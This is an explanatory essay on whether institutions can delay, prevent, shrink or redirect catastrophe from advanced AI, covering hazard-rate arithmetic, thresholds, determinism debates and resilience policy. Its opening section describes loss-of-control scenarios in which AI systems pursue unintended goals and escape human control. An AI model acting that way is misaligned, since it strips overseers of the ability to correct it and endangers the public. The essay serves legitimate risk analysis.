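# Whether human institutions can change the timing and scale of AI catastrophe

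## What it means to change the timing, probability, scale or form of a catastrophe

Governments, companies and international bodies have begun writing rules to prevent the very large-scale harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause. A treaty or a regulator might stop a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, or it might only postpone the catastrophe, make it smaller, or close one route to it while another stays open. The phrase "reducing risk" covers all of these, although they are very different achievements.

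### Routes to catastrophe, and the institutions in their way

The systems at issue are frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four ways these systems could lead to disaster: misuse, loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in.

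In misuse, a person or group uses AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons.

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and people cannot regain it or can do so only with extreme losses. This can happen without any malicious human, perhaps because the systems pursue goals their developers never intended. States competing for the lead in AI may go to war over it, or may hand military decisions to automated systems that escalate a clash before any human can step in. Lock-in is a permanent concentration of power in which a government or small group uses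 AI for surveillance and censorship until nobody can remove them from power.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also include accidents inside the organisations that build AI, such as the leak or theft of a dangerous model. The routes also make one another more likely. For example, a race between companies or states gives each a reason to skip safety tests, which increases the risk of loss of control.

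An institution here means a lasting set of rules and the body that applies them. States, treaties, regulators, courts and company boards all qualify, as do professional norms when a profession enforces them, but a chief executive's one-off decision to delay a product does not. Institutions need not be new or concerned with AI. A public health agency, for example, matters a great deal if the catastrophe is a pandemic. Institutions also don't always promote safety, since the states that sign treaties also race each other to develop AI.

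### One attack, four kinds of change

Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic but lacks the skill. An AI model supplies the missing knowledge, the group orders the DNA it needs from a commercial supplier, and in 2029 the group releases a pathogen that kills five million people. This is the counterfactual, or what happens without the rule under study.

Now suppose a law requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The supplier refuses the sale and the group gives up. The law has changed the *probability* of the catastrophe, in this case to zero. Most real rules would do less, and might lower the chance of such an attack from 10 percent to 4 percent.

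A different law, forbidding AI companies to release models with advanced biological skills, might change only the *timing* of the attack. The group waits two years, until a developer in another country publishes a model with the same skills that anyone can download for free. The attack then comes in 2031, with the same death toll.

*Scale* changes if the attack goes ahead on the original date but a health agency detects the outbreak within days and has vaccines and protective equipment ready, so 200,000 people die instead of five million.

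*Form* is the route by which the harm occurs. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that benchtop DNA synthesis machines could let a buyer avoid order screening altogether. If the group buys such a machine, the screening law has moved the attack from one supply route to another. The group might also abandon the pathogen and use AI to attack power grids instead. This is usually called displacement, and it may be only partial. If the second route is harder or less deadly than the first, the law has also lowered the probability or scale of the catastrophe.

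A rule that directly affects only timing can also change probability and scale, provided that somebody uses the time. A two-year delay gives the police two more years to find the group and laboratories two more years to prepare vaccines. Because these effects mix, they are hard to tell apart. If no attack has taken place by the end of 2029, an observer cannot tell whether the rule prevented one, postponed it or pushed it into a form that nobody is watching, or whether any group ever planned one.

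### Hazard rates and the arithmetic of delay

Mathematical models make the difference between timing and probability exact by means of the hazard rate. This is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The probability P that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is then

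P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. The economist Li Gan works a simple case: Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes a hazard of 1 percent a month lasting a year. Twelve months at 0.01 add up to H = 0.12, and 1 − e^(−0.12) is about 0.11, or 11 percent.

If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent in each month the world reaches, the chance over a year is a little below 12 percent, because the later months matter only if the world has come through the earlier ones. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, so the chance of getting through twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89. The remaining 0.11 is the chance of catastrophe.

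The cumulative hazard H and the probability of catastrophe P are nearly equal when both are small. As H grows, P rises more slowly, so a policy that halves H reduces P by a smaller fraction when H is large. Gan's main scenario has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which corresponds to H = 1.386. Halving H lowers that probability to 50 percent, a cut of one third. Halving H from 0.12 lowers the probability from 11 percent to about 6 percent, a cut of nearly half.

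Suppose that without a treaty the hazard is 1 percent a month throughout 2028 and then disappears, and that a treaty shifts this whole period to 2031. The treaty lowers the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2028 from 11 percent to zero, but the probability by the end of 2031 is 11 percent with or without it. The treaty delays the danger by three years, which are valuable to everyone who lives through them, but it does not change the probability that the catastrophe ever happens.

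*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers a series of risky technological experiments, each with a fixed chance of ending in catastrophe. Changing the dates of the experiments does not change the total probability of catastrophe. Stagnation can lower it, because some of the experiments then never take place.

The result depends on the assumption of a "fixed cumulative hazard". Delay can reduce the total hazard if people use the time to make the later technology safer, which is why Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. Delay can also increase the total, because some danger builds up with every month of waiting (state hazard). Other danger comes with each advance to a stronger system (step hazard). *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

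If a danger has no end date and its hazard stays at 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and the catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, after 100 months on average. A regulator that permanently halves the hazard doubles the average wait to 200 months, but the eventual probability is still 100 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard over all future time is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough. If the monthly hazard starts at 1 percent and halves every year, H adds up to 0.24 over all time and the eventual probability is about 21 percent. Holding the hazard at a low but constant level therefore only delays the catastrophe, and an institution has to keep lowering the hazard to have a chance of averting it.

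Risk estimates for a fixed period do not distinguish between preventing a catastrophe and delaying it beyond that period. The estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 falls by the same amount whether a policy eliminates the danger or delays it until 2031.

### Three thresholds for "catastrophe"

Probability also depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and researchers draw the line in very different places.

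*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses the lowest of three common thresholds for catastrophe. It counts any outcome that causes more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and his colleagues caution that these harms may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

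In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt uses a higher threshold, an event that kills 1 percent of the world's population within a decade. Today that would mean more than 80 million deaths, roughly eighty times the first threshold. He estimates that the historical rate of such events is about 2 percent a year, but 0.2 percent a year for events that kill 10 percent of humanity.

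Gan sets the third threshold at an irreversible loss of human control over AI, rather than at a number of deaths. Definitions of this threshold vary. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses the same underlying model, widens it to "a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI". The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes cases in which regaining control is possible but extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition and notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no consensus among the definitions in use, so they proposed grades. A "bounded" loss of control is very damaging but possible to contain, while a "strict" loss of control is permanent and of the greatest severity, such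 as human extinction.

Four invented events show how far the thresholds diverge.

| Event | Over 1 million deaths, 100 billion dollars or civilisation-scale harm | 1 percent of humanity killed within a decade | Irreversible loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack costs 150 billion dollars and kills nobody | Yes | No | No |
| Engineered pathogen kills 5 million people | Yes | No | No |
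| War over AI kills 100 million people in three years | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems escape human control for good, with few deaths at first | Yes, if judged a civilisation-scale harm | No | Yes |

Estimates that rest on different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable. One expert could, without contradiction, give a 20 percent chance to the first kind of catastrophe and a 1 percent chance to the third. The time periods also differ. Saeri's experts looked five years ahead, Steinhardt's figure is a rate per year over five centuries, and Gan models a burst of AI progress that lasts 18 months at full speed. The formula above can convert between periods if the hazard is roughly steady, but no formula can convert an estimate of deaths into an estimate of loss of control.

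A threshold can also make a change of scale look like a change of probability. In the earlier example, the health agency cuts the attack's death toll from five million to 200,000, which is below the first threshold's limit of 1 million deaths. If the financial loss also stays below its limit, a study using that threshold records a catastrophe averted, while a study using the second threshold records no change because even five million deaths would have been too few to count.

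### The rival answers

Five answers to the question of what institutions can do are in circulation, and some of them are compatible.

One view is that institutions can lower the probability of catastrophe. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the risks "serious but not insurmountable" and propose remedies for each: legal liability and restricted access to counter misuse, international coordination to counter races, and audits and better security to counter accidents. On this view, the danger depends heavily on how people build and use AI, which rules can change.

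Others, such as Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical constraints and economic incentives fix the course of technology, and that attempts to steer it "will only delay the inevitable". (This is Matthew Barnett, not Scher's co-author Peter Barnett.) Their position is close to what philosophers call technological determinism. They regard the full automation of work as inevitable, and they welcome it. Their argument applies to catastrophe only if we also assume that the technology brings the danger with it, whatever rules surround it.

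A third group focuses on scale. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor advocate resilience, a society's capacity to absorb, contain and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. They think drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters much worse. Their later essay for the institute, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, sets out ways to build resilience without such measures. Bengio and colleagues also consider resilience important, because they think other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents, but they present it as one layer among several.

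The more pessimistic answer is that institutions change only the form of the harm, so that reducing one risk increases another. Barnett and Scher do not make that claim, but their ratings of possible futures show the pattern. Under light regulation, they rate the risk of misuse as high and the risks of war and lock-in as medium. If the United States government instead takes charge of AI development and races to dominate it, they rate the risk of misuse as low and the other two as high. They rate the risk of loss of control as high in both cases. These ratings are their own judgments and are not based on measurements.

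Barnett and Scher give the fifth answer, that only an international halt to frontier AI development would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. They concede that lesser arrangements can reduce particular dangers, but think the reductions are not enough. The halt might have to last decades while researchers learn to build such systems safely. Matthew Barnett and his co-authors think humanity cannot forgo a technology with such large and immediate advantages, so in their view no institution could sustain a halt that long.

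## The argument that institutions can only delay advanced AI

The argument that advanced AI is inevitable starts with technology in general and turns to AI only at the end. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. In their analogy, bans and treaties are barriers in the water, but the stream still reaches the valley floor. The argument has four steps, some supported by much better evidence than others.

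### From the telescope to full automation

Technologies depend on earlier technologies. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, and electric lighting required electric power. These dependencies form a "tech tree" that no one designed. Hardly anyone disputes this first step of the argument, but it implies only that a technology cannot come before its prerequisites. It leaves open whether a society will develop a technology once it can.

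The second step is that once a technology becomes possible, someone soon builds it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Whole societies can converge too. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet when Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency and tax-collecting bureaucracies. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

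Simultaneous discovery shows that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have learned the same method of smelting aluminium from Héroult that year. Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence about institutions, since no government was trying to stop people from smelting aluminium or making telephones. The record is also biased, because historians can count the inventions that two people made independently but not the feasible ones that nobody made.

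The third step of the argument concerns deliberate opposition. Barnett and colleagues set aside the decline of nuclear power in the United States because coal and gas are good substitutes for it, and a technology with a good substitute is easy to restrict. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years. Human cloning seems to be an exception, but one generation of restraint is weak evidence because the competitive benefits of cloning would take decades or centuries to arrive.

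The machinery and encryption cases show that technology gets past one country's restrictions when other countries want it. They do not show what happens when all the leading countries enforce the same rule, as an international halt to AI would require.

The last step of the argument is that AI is one of the technologies nobody can forgo. A machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refuses AI would fall behind in nearly every industry at once. Tools that assist people would not let it keep up. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms unattended. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation is inevitable, though they allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible".

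### Technological completion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so a society that never builds carts can still satisfy it by finding another way to move heavy loads. It doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive or in what order. It is also conditional, because a civilisation that collapsed or permanently gave up research would never complete the tree. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that Bostrom was similarly guarded about a future transformed by superintelligence. He thought it would happen only if current trends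 in technology continue and superintelligence is feasible, and he considered both conditions likely but not certain.

Bostrom still saw value in trying to steer technology. He proposed speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones, an approach now known as differential technological development. If every capability will eventually be developed, the order in which they arrive is one of the few things people can still influence.

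### How competition narrows the choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. He explained what he thinks causes convergence in a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

Scholars who study the decisions and dead ends in a technology's development tend to find people making choices, while those who study change over centuries tend to find trends that nobody chose. Farming, for example, spread even though the median person's health probably got worse for a long time after it began. Dafoe thinks both groups are right at their own scale, and that military and economic competition connects the choices to the trends.

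Most groups can ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. The others then come under pressure to adopt it too, and those that refuse lose resources to those that don't. This can happen without anyone wanting it and without a war. A government can adopt a weapon because it foresees losing a war without it, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing planes.

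Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years. In his telling, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the skill. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. The choice to live without modern weapons lasted only until a stronger power overturned it.

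Even so, it had lasted roughly 200 years, much longer than the decades that Barnett and Scher's proposed halt to frontier AI might have to last.

The mechanism works only if the technology confers a real advantage, some group adopts it, and that group can reach the rest. Japan could hold out because it was an island, and could not have done so on the Asian steppe. The pressure may also take generations to arrive. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal and that the world now has more of a shared culture, both of which could loosen the constraint. He thinks it still operates because the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

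AI meets some of these conditions better than steamships did. Software crosses borders in seconds, so a single country that abstained from AI would probably have less time than Japan had. But the mechanism also requires a first adopter. If every country able to build a dangerous system held back, none would face that pressure, and the outcome would depend on whether rivals could trust and check one another.

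### Unused wheels and small causes

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, disputes the claim of convergence in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided before each person's birth whether to save or damn them. The Aztecs, he points out, put wheels on children's toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised roads, one more than sixty miles long, but had no wheeled vehicles. The usual explanation, that Mesoamerica lacked draught animals, doesn't explain the absence of wheelbarrows, which people can push themselves. Roman builders had a concrete so durable that engineers have only recently learned how to reproduce it.

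These cases refute the strict claim that the same problem always leads to the same technology. Barnett and colleagues make a looser claim, that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies in "roughly" the same order, and a few exceptions do not refute it. A determinist can add that the exceptions did not last. The Spanish brought wheels, horses and guns, and cars are now common in Mexico City. Dafoe's mechanism predicts this pattern, in which an isolated society can go without a useful technology until a society that has it arrives.

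Drago replies that such a claim is unfalsifiable. If any technology that people fail to develop is judged afterwards not to have been decisive, and any delay counts as temporary, no evidence could count against the theory. This criticism is fair for the historical cases, where people judge what was decisive after the fact, but less fair for AI, because Barnett and colleagues say in advance that full automation is decisive. They would be wrong if the world had the means to automate all work and did not do so for fifty years. However, nobody can run this test before having to decide what to do about AI.

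Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Solar power could not compete with coal at first, but governments and investors supported it. Costs fell as manufacturers gained experience, and solar now competes on price. Institutions changed which option the economic incentives favoured, so they did not have to resist those incentives for ever.

He hopes to repeat this with AI that assists people instead of replacing them, partly because the autonomous agents of 2025 were unreliable. That advantage of assistive AI has shrunk, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Barnett and colleagues also already grant that people can choose between energy sources, because one can replace another. The two sides disagree about whether a human with an AI assistant can replace an AI working alone.

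Critics on the online forum LessWrong have also objected that small causes can change the course of history. They argue that a few people and moments determine most of what happens, so similar starting points can lead to very different outcomes. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but casting thousands of characters was laborious, and the invention transformed Europe instead.

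*Human agency at stake*, a reply on the same forum, accepts that such differences can persist for a long time but denies that they are permanent. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but nobody used such vessels in combat for almost two centuries, because the supporting technology did not exist. Printing in Chinese and in Latin script developed separately for centuries, until digital typography served both.

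So small causes can change when a technology arrives, but it is harder to show that they can prevent a useful one from ever arriving. Their influence is also a problem for anyone who wants to steer technology, because if accidents decide the course of history, nobody can predict the long-run effect of a treaty. Dafoe recalls a related worry of the political theorist Langdon Winner, that societies drift amid unintended consequences, directed by neither structure nor choice.

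### Forecasts as theories of history

Fisher and Severini question how anyone could know that a technology is inevitable. They sort forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it, and argue that the two camps disagree more about history than about AI. Every forecaster must take a position on three questions that science cannot settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far into the past and future one can sensibly extrapolate, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate.

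Extrapolation has a poor record on both sides. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks growth always levels off, fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now about 92 percent.

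This is a good argument against certainty, but it does less to undermine the view that advanced AI is very likely, which Fisher and Severini call the weak form of transformationalism and accept as defensible. The Mechanize argument also doesn't need all of the assumptions they criticise. It doesn't need exponential growth, for example, because slow progress leads to the same technologies as fast progress, provided that it doesn't stop. It does need machines to be capable of every human task, which Barnett and colleagues assert in half a sentence. That has become easier to believe since Fisher and Severini wrote. At the time, the economist Daron Acemoglu could still argue that systems trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans, but AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

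The remaining assumption is that societies will keep competing as they have in the past. Past societies competed with no effective authority above them and little knowledge of where a technology would lead. A world that foresees a danger and has treaties and inspectors may behave differently, but the history of earlier inventions can't settle whether it will.

### From inevitable AI to inevitable catastrophe

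Even if the determinists are right that somebody will certainly build advanced AI, it does not follow that a catastrophe will happen. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe is the probability that somebody builds it, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. If the determinists are right, the first probability is 100 percent, but this has no bearing on the second.

The conclusion that institutions cannot lower the risk requires a further premise, that the danger is the same whenever people build AI, whoever builds it and whatever safeguards they use. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same assumption about timing when they treat the cumulative hazard as fixed. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that the risk is fixed, perhaps at 10 percent. Catastrophe would be inevitable only if the fixed risk were close to 100 percent, or if the hazard continued forever at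 a rate that nobody could reduce.

Barnett and colleagues defend neither claim. They write about the automation of work, which they expect to bring medical cures and great wealth, and they never argue that catastrophe is inevitable. Drago quotes less optimistic writings by the Mechanize founders. Matthew Barnett has estimated a two-in-three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within a century. The company answers that people could live on investments, charity and government redistribution, which it expects to spread the wealth widely. On this account, the technology is certain to arrive, but its effects on people depend partly on institutions.

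An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Let the chance of catastrophe be 30 percent if a careless developer builds the first dangerous system and 10 percent if a careful one does. At present the careful developer has a 20 percent chance of being first, so the overall risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 percent. A regulator then raises the careful developer's chance to 60 percent, for instance by refusing licences to companies that skip tests. The risk falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 percent, although somebody builds the system in either case. (The sum leaves out every later developer, each of whom would add some danger.)

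There are good reasons to think the premise is false. Dafoe's standard example of a safeguard is the seatbelt. Engineers could have designed it before the car, but drivers had to wait decades for it. If seatbelts had been ready from the start, the car would have arrived on the same date and killed fewer people. Vaccines work similarly if scientists can develop them before the disease spreads. Delay also helps if people use the time to prepare safeguards.

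The Mechanize essay cites nuclear weapons as proof that nobody can stop a decisive technology. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report it as an attack. He was right, and a different judgement might have started a nuclear war. His decision had no effect on the technology, since both countries still had their missiles afterwards. Although the incident is therefore weak evidence against technological determinism, it strongly supports the claim that a weapon's existence does not determine how much harm it does.

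*Human agency at stake* reaches a similar position, though it sides with the determinists about technology. It calls automation inevitable but holds that the distribution of its consequences depends on who owns the machines and what they use them for. It allows one exception to inevitability, a cataclysm that destroys humanity or returns it to the Stone Age. A large enough catastrophe from an early AI system would therefore halt the automation that the paper otherwise considers inevitable.

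A determinist still has a serious reply based on Dafoe's mechanism. If competition forces everyone to adopt AI, it may also force them to drop any safeguard that slows them down. A company that spends six months on testing loses customers to one that spends six days. Careless development would then be as certain as the technology itself, and developers' initial good intentions would hardly affect the probability of catastrophe.

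How far this argument holds depends on what a safeguard costs and who pays for it. Some safeguards make a system more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and competition would favour those. Others protect only outsiders, and a company gains nothing by adopting them if its rivals don't. A state can require these safeguards of every company in its market, so that no company loses by complying, but no authority has comparable power over states. If Dafoe is right about competition, institutions should find it easier to impose costly safeguards within a country than between rival countries.

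Steering also has practical limits. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that to favour a safer path, someone has to identify two feasible paths and predict where each leads. Knowing even one feasible next step is valuable enough to found a company on, and the indirect effects of a technology are notoriously hard to foresee. He still considers the idea of steering very important, and describes the whole field of AI safety as a bet on it. The difficulty is a reason to expect many attempts to fail, but it does not show that none can succeed.

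### Whether the belief fulfils itself

Belief that advanced AI is inevitable may help to bring it about. Fisher and Severini trace the idea to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. A government that is certain its rival will build them has little reason to propose a treaty and a strong reason to hurry. The rival sees it hurrying and becomes equally certain that it must be trying to build them. Both governments then act as the other expected, even if both would have preferred to wait. Fisher and Severini think that if the technology does become inevitable, these beliefs will be a large part of the reason.

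An earlier study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, described in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. Bareis and Katzenbach saw a "lock-in" effect, in which governments that have made promises and investments then need the results and returns. *The Stories We Govern By* itself compares three manifestos, one that warns of extinction, one that celebrates faster growth and one that focuses on present harms, and argues that such stories narrow the range of policies that people consider viable. Such studies can show how governments justify their decisions, but not that a government with a different story would have decided differently.

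Mechanize ends its essay with a job advertisement. Drago considers the doctrine of inevitability its best recruiting tool, and he asks why anyone would need to recruit for something that is bound to happen. Mechanize's position is consistent, since it claims only that the outcome is inevitable and wants engineers to reach it sooner. Drago's stronger argument is that talent was scarce. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher more than a billion dollars, and if so few people can do the work, their refusal would slow it down. This leverage is probably weakening as AI does a growing share of the laboratories' own research.

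Dafoe warns against the opposite mistake of giving people a naive picture of what they can change, because they may then work on changes that competition will cancel out. Belief that advanced AI is inevitable is only part of what drives the race. If the technology does bring wealth and military power, governments have a motive to build it whether or not they hold that belief. If they gave it up, a joint halt would seem worth negotiating, but each government would still need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

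## Whether institutions can limit the scale of harm or only change its form

Even if someone will inevitably build advanced AI, institutions can still affect what happens when it fails. Most technological failures stay small because an operator, a regulator or an emergency service stops them from spreading, so a catastrophe usually happens only when several safeguards also fail. Such safeguards might not work against an irreversible loss of control, and an institution strong enough to block one route to catastrophe might open another.

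### How a local failure grows

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a method from engineering to break the path to catastrophe into steps and ask which barrier could stop it at each one. They don't estimate how likely any step is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) divides pathways for the same purpose.

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system control a regional grid. After a faulty update, the system misreads demand and disconnects several power stations at once. The disconnection is the trigger, and an energy regulator could have prevented it by requiring tests of each update, or an engineer's approval before the system disconnects more than one station.

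The failure then spreads. Mobile networks lose power, then card payments and fuel deliveries stop. Neighbouring companies run the same AI model, so the same error occurs on their grids. A regulator can limit the spread by requiring companies to use different AI suppliers, and grid operators can cut off the affected region. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a precedent from finance. Automated trading seems to have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and regulators responded with curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast.

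Detection fails if the company's monitoring software relies on the same faulty model and shows normal readings. An outside inspector or a national incident centre could notice the problem if it has its own instruments. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together when they share a network or source of information.

Next, the response fails because engineers know what to repair but cannot reach one another by phone, and the delay keeps the phones down for longer. Giving emergency services their own radios and settling in law who is in charge would help. Switching off the AI system would prevent further errors but would not restart the power stations.

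Whether the damage lasts depends on fuel reserves, spare equipment, hospitals, foreign aid and a functioning government. A country could lose many thousands of people in such a blackout and still recover. The harm would have to be permanent to count as an existential catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki express this last distinction as a sum:

P(existential catastrophe) = p × (1 − Q) + R

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity avoids permanent loss if one happens. R is the probability of a permanent loss that involves no such catastrophe, for instance a slow slide into powerlessness.

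Suppose p is 20 percent, Q is 75 percent and R is zero. The existential risk is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percent. Better emergency services then prevent half of the catastrophes, but only ones from which humanity would have recovered anyway. This lowers p to 10 percent and Q to 50 percent, so the existential risk is still 5 percent. Halving the chance of catastrophe is an enormous achievement, but here it doesn't change the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control. Q falls only because the milder cases have disappeared, not because the services made anything worse.

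### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can do most of their work to limit harm after a model exists. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

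Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most used decades-old statistical methods. Epic, a health software company, built a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which gives everyone more time.

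The long path from model to effect also offers many places to intervene. In phishing, for example, a fraudster sends emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so safeguards inside the model will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would also defend against engineered pathogens outside the model, at the point where an attacker has to buy materials.

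They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can have powerful AI. These include licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many people already know how to build these systems and the cost keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to become harsher every year to have the same effect.

Nonproliferation also leaves society with a single line of defence. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, one flaw exposes them all, much as shared flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. A country that has relied on keeping a model secret will be badly prepared when somebody steals it. Instead of nonproliferation, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for network defenders.

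The historical examples support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well for accidents and everyday misuse. The examples have less bearing on war, because the two deliberately exclude military AI from their analysis.

### What has changed since 2025

Some of the essay's technical judgements have dated quickly. It described unreliability as a major barrier to useful AI agents, but that barrier is now much lower in software work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That claim is harder to defend now that laboratories rely on AI in their own research.

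They had said beforehand that such progress would not change their view. According to the guide, the important limits lie outside AI systems, in laws, organisations and slow real-world experiments, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. The economy has so far behaved as they expected. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, disputes their views on safety but agrees that effects on jobs will be slow. However, *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start does not prove that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

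The slow-adoption argument is weakest for deliberate attacks. In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model on the day of its release, while a hospital may take years to replace its software. In such cases, slow adoption protects nobody and leaves defenders more vulnerable.

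Their case against restrictions on misuse therefore depends on the balance between attack and defence. They are fairly optimistic about it, because defenders have for years used automated tools to search for software flaws on a scale that no human could match. But they admit that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a time, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They think AI could upset it again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

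The reply also gives restrictions a modest role. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so withholding a dangerous model gives defenders a few months at most to prepare. In Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model with strong hacking skills so they could secure their software. Kapoor and Narayanan call such efforts important but insufficient. Such a restriction directly changes only the timing of an attack, but the repairs defenders make in the meantime reduce its scale.

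In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner also accepts that AI could make mass attacks much easier and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that strict nonproliferation is the answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also has a practical problem, since it requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local bodies to improve their defences. They call the United States government's efforts so far underwhelming. But a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, so restriction is tempting even where resilience would work better.

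### Survivors, time and working institutions

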